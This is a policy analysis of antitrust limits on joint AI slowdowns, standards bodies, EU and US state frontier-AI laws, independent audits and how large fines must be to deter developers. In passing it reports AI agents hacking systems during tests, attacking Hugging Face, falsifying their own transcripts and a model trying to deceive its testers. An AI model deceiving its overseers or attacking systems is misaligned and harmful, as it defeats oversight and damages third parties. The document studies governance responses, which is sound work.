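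Even well-intentioned agreements between developers face a legal problem. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering justifications. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that an agreement to pause development could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

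Courts may not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe affecting people who had never bought the product, but no company can count on that.

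The risk depends heavily on how companies arrange a slowdown. The table draws mainly on Felstead's analysis.

| Arrangement | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies help write a voluntary safety test, and each decides how to use it | Usually manageable, if the process is fair |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test can still hold back another's product |
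| Companies formally agree to pause together | High |
| A law requires every company to stop at a set threshold | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, but these steps also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. For example, if an embedded evaluator told OpenAI whether Anthropic was keeping its promise, the arrangement would be more trustworthy but also more exposed to a lawsuit.

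On September 21, little more than a week after Amodei published his first pacing essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. Public support for the same idea does not prove that the companies made a deal. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

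### What the law allows standards bodies to do

Writing a shared test carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a pace. American courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards bodies, and a 2004 law lets qualifying bodies that notify the government limit their liability to actual damages. To qualify, a body must be open and balanced, and offer a fair process and a right of appeal. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part, so SAFA's founders would still be at risk.

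A case from the 1980s suggests what SAFA would have to avoid. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and they won narrowly. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel pipe makers. The equivalent at SAFA would be competitors of open-model developers packing a committee to pass a benchmark that open models would fail.

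Enforcing a private standard through a boycott is riskier still. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer of gas burners to sue after gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without an industry seal of approval. The manufacturer claimed that its competitors had influenced the tests. Courts have since become less quick to condemn boycotts, but SAFA would still risk a lawsuit if it asked cloud companies, some of which make competing models, not to run models that had failed its tests.

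Government oversight would give SAFA authority and could also help protect its founders from antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange had violated antitrust law by cutting off a broker's connections to its members without a hearing, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates because the SEC supervised them. SAFA's founders have dropped government oversight, the feature of the FINRA model that could best protect them in court.

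European law leads to similar results through different rules. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition but allows some whose benefits outweigh the harm. To be allowed, an agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some competition in place. According to the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard will normally be lawful if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use the standard on fair terms.

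A safety standard that companies had to follow would fall outside that safe zone but could still be lawful. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement by manufacturers to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient washing machines, because the savings outweighed the loss of choice. This is probably the most helpful European precedent for an agreement not to release unsafe models.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning their cars' emissions better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. An AI safety standard should therefore set a minimum for safety work and never stop a company from exceeding it. The standard should limit capabilities only if there is very strong evidence that nothing milder would work.

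### The proposed exemptions

Several members of Congress want to give AI companies limited legal protection when they cooperate against security threats. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, announced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let companies share information and help each other against threats such as model theft and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026).

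The protection is weaker than the word "exemption" suggests. A related House amendment from June (House Rules Committee, 2026) made it a defence that a company could raise after being sued. The company would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only for a permitted purpose.

It is also unclear how much the bill would help with a safety standard. Google's head of government affairs welcomed it as a way to work together on "much-needed standard and benchmarks", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. PolicyRisk's short summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says the bill covers "limited delays or restrictions" for defined security risks. But the sponsors have presented it mainly as protection against foreign adversaries, and the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) stresses competition with China. The bill might not cover developers who jointly delayed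 a model because it had tried to deceive its testers. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The headline suggests that the administration suspected them of trying to shut out competitors. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and less antitrust enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

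Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a company could sincerely want a law and also want an exemption that lets it act while Congress decides. The danger is that the exemption would outlast the reason for it, or that companies would use safety meetings to discuss prices and launch dates. To guard against this, the exemption could expire after a year or two, cover only named risks and require an official to attend the meetings.

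Most specialists would rather have guidance than an exemption. In November, a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found almost no support for a special law (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One expert pointed to the "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standards body could work under current law. Several wanted the Justice Department or the FTC to review specific plans in advance, which both agencies can already do. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

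Advance review would suit SAFA well, since its founders could submit its rules before launching it. It is much less useful in an emergency because, as Just Security points out, such reviews often take months, and a dangerous model could be in use by then. The agencies could shorten the wait by publishing general guidance on what competitors may do together. They opened an inquiry on this in February 2026, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told them that cooperation on AI can help competition unless it restricts output, coordinates prices or suppresses innovation. Shared tests would easily meet those conditions, but a joint slowdown probably would not.

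Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified threshold, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. The law could also bind Meta, SpaceXAI and any start-up that chose not to join SAFA.

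## Enforcing a common standard

A developer may ignore a safety standard if breaking it has few consequences. No common standard exists yet, but some governments have passed laws that could support one. Regulators also began using older powers after the incidents of summer 2026.

### From public promises to loss of market access

Public commitments are the weakest means of enforcement. Anyone can criticise a company for breaking its word, but six of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had still not published the safety policy they promised. A broken promise has legal consequences mainly when it misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

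Publishing a company's failures puts more pressure on it. Journalists and independent evaluators can already do this, although evaluators usually need the developer's agreement to publish what they learned in confidence. A standards body could go further and list which members had met each requirement. Such a list would probably worry a developer most when it was seeking large business customers or selling shares. Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can also sue it for misleading them about a serious failure.

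Contracts can make a particular breach cost the developer money. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to meet a standard, and could cancel the contract if an auditor found a breach. Large customers already have the bargaining power to ask for this. Members of a standards body could also each deposit money with a neutral arbitrator, who would pay it out after a breach. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages far above the likely loss, so competitors can't simply agree to fine each other hundreds of millions of dollars.

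Insurers and government buyers can make safety a condition of doing business. American law requires nuclear plant operators to carry liability insurance, and the insurers inspect the plants. No such law covers frontier developers, and insurers have few past claims to help them price the risk of a catastrophe. Government purchasing is a more practical tool for now. Before federal agencies use a cloud service, an independent assessor normally checks its security under a programme called FedRAMP. Agencies could require a similar check in their AI contracts, but a developer that earned most of its money elsewhere could refuse and give up the sales.

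Few authorities can fine a frontier developer for breaking an AI safety rule. The European Commission and California's attorney general can do so now, and officials in New York and Illinois will be able to from January 2027.

The strongest penalty is to keep a model off the market. The Commission has clear legal power to do this in the European Union. The United States has no general law that lets a regulator block a model as unsafe, though Fortune (2026) reported that the government intervened over Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Otherwise, someone would have to sue and persuade a court to order the company to stop.

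### What the EU requires and what its code adds

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. Developers must evaluate these models and try to make them misbehave, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't require an outsider to carry out the evaluations.

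That requirement comes from the voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to test its model itself and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. It can skip the outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. People can dispute whether the first exception applies, because outside testing is partly meant to find out whether the new model is as safe.

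The code also gives evaluators some of what they have struggled to negotiate. After release, a signatory must give a suitable number of them free access to the most capable public version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not train on their test questions without permission, or retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings if they act responsibly and follow a disclosure procedure. But the developer publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators and applies them itself.

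A developer can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. The Act still applies to it, and it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The code is therefore more than a suggestion, but breaking one of its clauses is not automatically illegal.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give the evaluators access through an interface or other technical means, which can include source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

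The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. A developer could therefore lose hundreds of millions of euros for turning away the Commission's experts, a much greater risk than the bad publicity it might get for turning away METR. These experts would have the legal backing that embedded evaluators lack, but only during the Commission's inquiry.

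The Act's main weakness is that it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, and an unreleased research model accounted for most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). A model that a company uses only internally, as Anthropic plans for its "Model 2", might also fall outside the Act.

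### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which New York has since amended. The three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some new frontier models could fall below that computing threshold.

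SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, a subject the European Act may not cover. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and protects certain whistleblowers.

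SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A developer has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards, and to report for each model the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It could comply by reporting that none did. The law also does not give evaluators or state agencies the right to test a model.

The law lets companies design their own safety practices and then provides for checking what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to collect evidence while the technology is changing quickly. Rules written too early could lock in bad policies, and waiting could leave the public exposed. But the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents,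 and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The report calls for more checking of developers even though one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The concern about incidents is justified. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody's life is at risk. Most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would count only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law might therefore cover agents that falsified their own transcripts but not a swarm that hacked a company openly. The European code, by comparison, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

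New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Legislators originally also passed an audit requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement was dropped after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

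Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty doesn't begin until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins.

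This is the only American AI law with such a duty, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and must get access to all the materials it needs while following the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Illinois Senate Democrats say in their summary that developers will have to publish a redacted version of the audit report. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law only encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practices in what they disclose.

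The table compares what the four laws say about outsiders.

| Law | In force | Outside evaluation or audit | Right of access | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Not in the Act; the voluntary code requires it, with exceptions | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | None required; developers disclose what outsiders did | None | $1 million per violation |
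| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None required | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual compliance audit | The auditor, to necessary materials | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a developer followed the law and its own published framework, however weak that framework is. The developer also hires the auditor, an arrangement that has caused problems in other industries. The fine is low compared with the cost of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a reasonably thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first one might save as much as it paid in fines.

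The law would be much more useful if the auditor had to check the company against a common standard as well as the company's own framework. Illinois could then take the technical detail from a standards body and add the legal duty that the body's standard lacked.

### Voluntary arrangements with Washington

The federal government has more expertise in testing frontier models than any state, but its arrangements with developers are voluntary. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September order from President Trump that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers the same technology. The government's testing centre has also changed its name again, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center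 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. That is better access than many private evaluators get. But NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can ignore what the centre finds.

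The centre could still provide tests for a common standard. DualChem, its first benchmark with the company Scale AI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale keeps the questions private. In tests of about 30 frontier models, the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. On November 24, the centre also asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Agreeing on how to measure this would help settle the kind of dispute that OpenAI's and Amazon's different thresholds could cause.

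A separate arrangement covers government access before release. *Executive Order 14409* (2026, Federal Register), which Trump signed on June 2, has the National Security Agency (NSA) use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public gets the model. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

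The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the arrangement could become something companies feel obliged to follow. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it will, because they don't know its terms. The government completed the detailed framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a post that Fortune quoted, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained about "secret, voluntary rules".

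There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Hiding the rules for using the tests is much harder to justify, because outsiders can't tell whether a company kept an agreement if they don't know what it agreed to.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a related criticism. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and no outside expert checks for mistakes. The article proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. This seems a practical way to get independent assessment without publishing the tests, though it would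 cover only models' hacking ability.

The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
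2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The fourth layer is a sensible addition, because evaluators who find something alarming need to be able to tell someone who can overrule management. The third layer leaves out most of what earlier disputes over access were about. As reported, the accord doesn't specify what the evaluator may see or publish, and it creates no new legal duty, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation.

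The accord may still be useful to a regulator. A company that publicly promises outside evaluation and then misrepresents what its evaluators were able to check could face a claim of deception.

### The federal bill that OpenAI backs

Congress could replace these promises with legal requirements. The leading proposal on outside audits is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced on July 23 with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports, risk-management frameworks and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, depending on the developer's size.

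On September 10, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Five days later, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Because OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill, it can still oppose the strictest provisions later.

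The bill's uniform national standards are meant to prevent differing state laws. Depending on the final wording, they might also override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit happens. A federal audit requirement would be an improvement for the other 49 states, but a weak requirement that replaced state law could leave the public worse off than two or three competing state requirements would.

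An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. Licensing would stop a company from hiring an obviously unqualified auditor. But under the draft, developers would still choose among the licensed organisations and pay them, as banks did with credit rating agencies. Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study such a licensing system.

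Congress was moving slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Inquiries and lawsuits after the incidents

Without waiting for Congress, the FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

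California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4.

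These cases may reveal more than evaluators could learn through voluntary access. A company facing a lawsuit or subpoena cannot limit the other side to thirty quotations from its agents' reasoning. But lawyers will decide which questions to ask, and what they learn may stay confidential for years, or never become public if the case settles.

An FTC case could also lead to compulsory outside assessment. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted a 20-year privacy order in 2012 that required an independent assessment every two years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

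The assessments were disappointing. The accounting firm PwC, which Facebook hired, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively between early 2015 and early 2017, even though Facebook learned during that time that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. A legal duty to hire an assessor therefore achieves little if the assessor doesn't examine the right things. An FTC order against an AI developer would need to specify the assessor's access as carefully as a good voluntary agreement does.

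Private lawsuits could give even a voluntary common standard some force. A court can treat a company's failure to meet a widely accepted industry standard as evidence of negligence. Meeting the standard is not a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios, although most of the industry hadn't adopted them. An AI developer could likewise lose a case despite following a standard that its competitors had kept too low.

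### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer can gain $100 million by breaking a rule, perhaps by skipping a test and launching early. Call the gain *G*, the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach *p*, and the fine *F*. Considering only the money, the company loses by cheating if

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G*/*p*

If *p* is 0.3, the fine has to exceed $100 million ÷ 0.3, or about $333 million.

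The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which reaches $333 million at a turnover of about $11.1 billion. In California, a single violation carries a fine of at most $1 million, so prosecutors would have to prove at least 334 separate violations. Some breaches involve several violations, such as a skipped procedure, a false statement and a missed report, but prosecutors would struggle to find hundreds in one decision to launch early.

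Evaluator access helps by raising *p*. The 0.3 might represent the chance that a whistleblower or a visible accident exposes the breach. If an embedded evaluator also has an independent 70% chance of finding it, the chance that the breach goes undetected is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. That raises *p* to 0.79 and lowers the necessary fine to about $127 million.

This calculation assumes that everything the evaluator finds reaches somebody who can impose a fine. If redactions and confidentiality terms let only half of its findings through, the evaluator adds a 35% chance of punishment instead of 70%. The company then escapes with probability 0.7 × 0.65, so *p* is about 0.55 and the necessary fine is about $183 million. If the evaluator can tell nobody outside the company, *p* stays at 0.3. An evaluator's right to brief regulators can therefore matter as much as its access to the models.

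The next table shows the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, if the authorities always impose the maximum fine. The expected penalty has to be above $100 million to deter the company.

| Maximum fine | No evaluator (*p* = 0.3) | Half of findings reach a regulator (*p* ≈ 0.55) | All findings do (*p* = 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, developer with $20 billion turnover: $600 million | $180 million | $327 million | $474 million |
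| EU, developer with $5 billion turnover: $150 million | $45 million | $82 million | $119 million |
| Illinois or New York, later violation: $3 million | $0.9 million | $1.6 million | $2.4 million |
| California, one violation: $1 million | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |

The evaluator makes the difference in the second row, where a developer with $5 billion in turnover would profit from cheating without an evaluator but not with one who could report everything. The state fines are too small to deter cheating even if detection is certain (*p* = 1), because a company would pay $1 million to gain $100 million. States that want evaluators to deter cheating will have to raise their fines, for example by tying them to revenue as the EU does.

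The invented detection rates make the European figures look more precise than they are. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so it will rarely impose the maximum. An evaluator and a whistleblower may both miss the same well-hidden breach, which would make *p* lower than in the calculation. And a company may care little about a fine that arrives after years of appeals.

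The gain could also be much larger. If being first with a new model were worth $1 billion, then at a *p* of 0.3 the fine would have to exceed $3.3 billion, and under the 3% limit only a company with a turnover of more than $111 billion could be fined that much. The power to take the model off the market is a better deterrent to such a breach, because it removes the gain.

An embedded evaluator can also reduce the gain from a breach by finding it early. Suppose the $100 million would arrive evenly over a year, but the company stops receiving it once caught, usually after three months. The company then keeps $25 million if caught and $100 million if not. With *p* at 0.79, its expected gain is about $41 million, and a fine of about $52 million would be enough to deter it.

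Fines are least effective at deterring the worst outcomes, because a company that caused a catastrophe might owe far more than it owned, and a larger fine that it couldn't pay would not change its decision. Regulators would have to penalise developers for skipping a test or disabling a monitor before anyone was hurt. At present, they would seldom know about either unless the developer or someone inside it told them.
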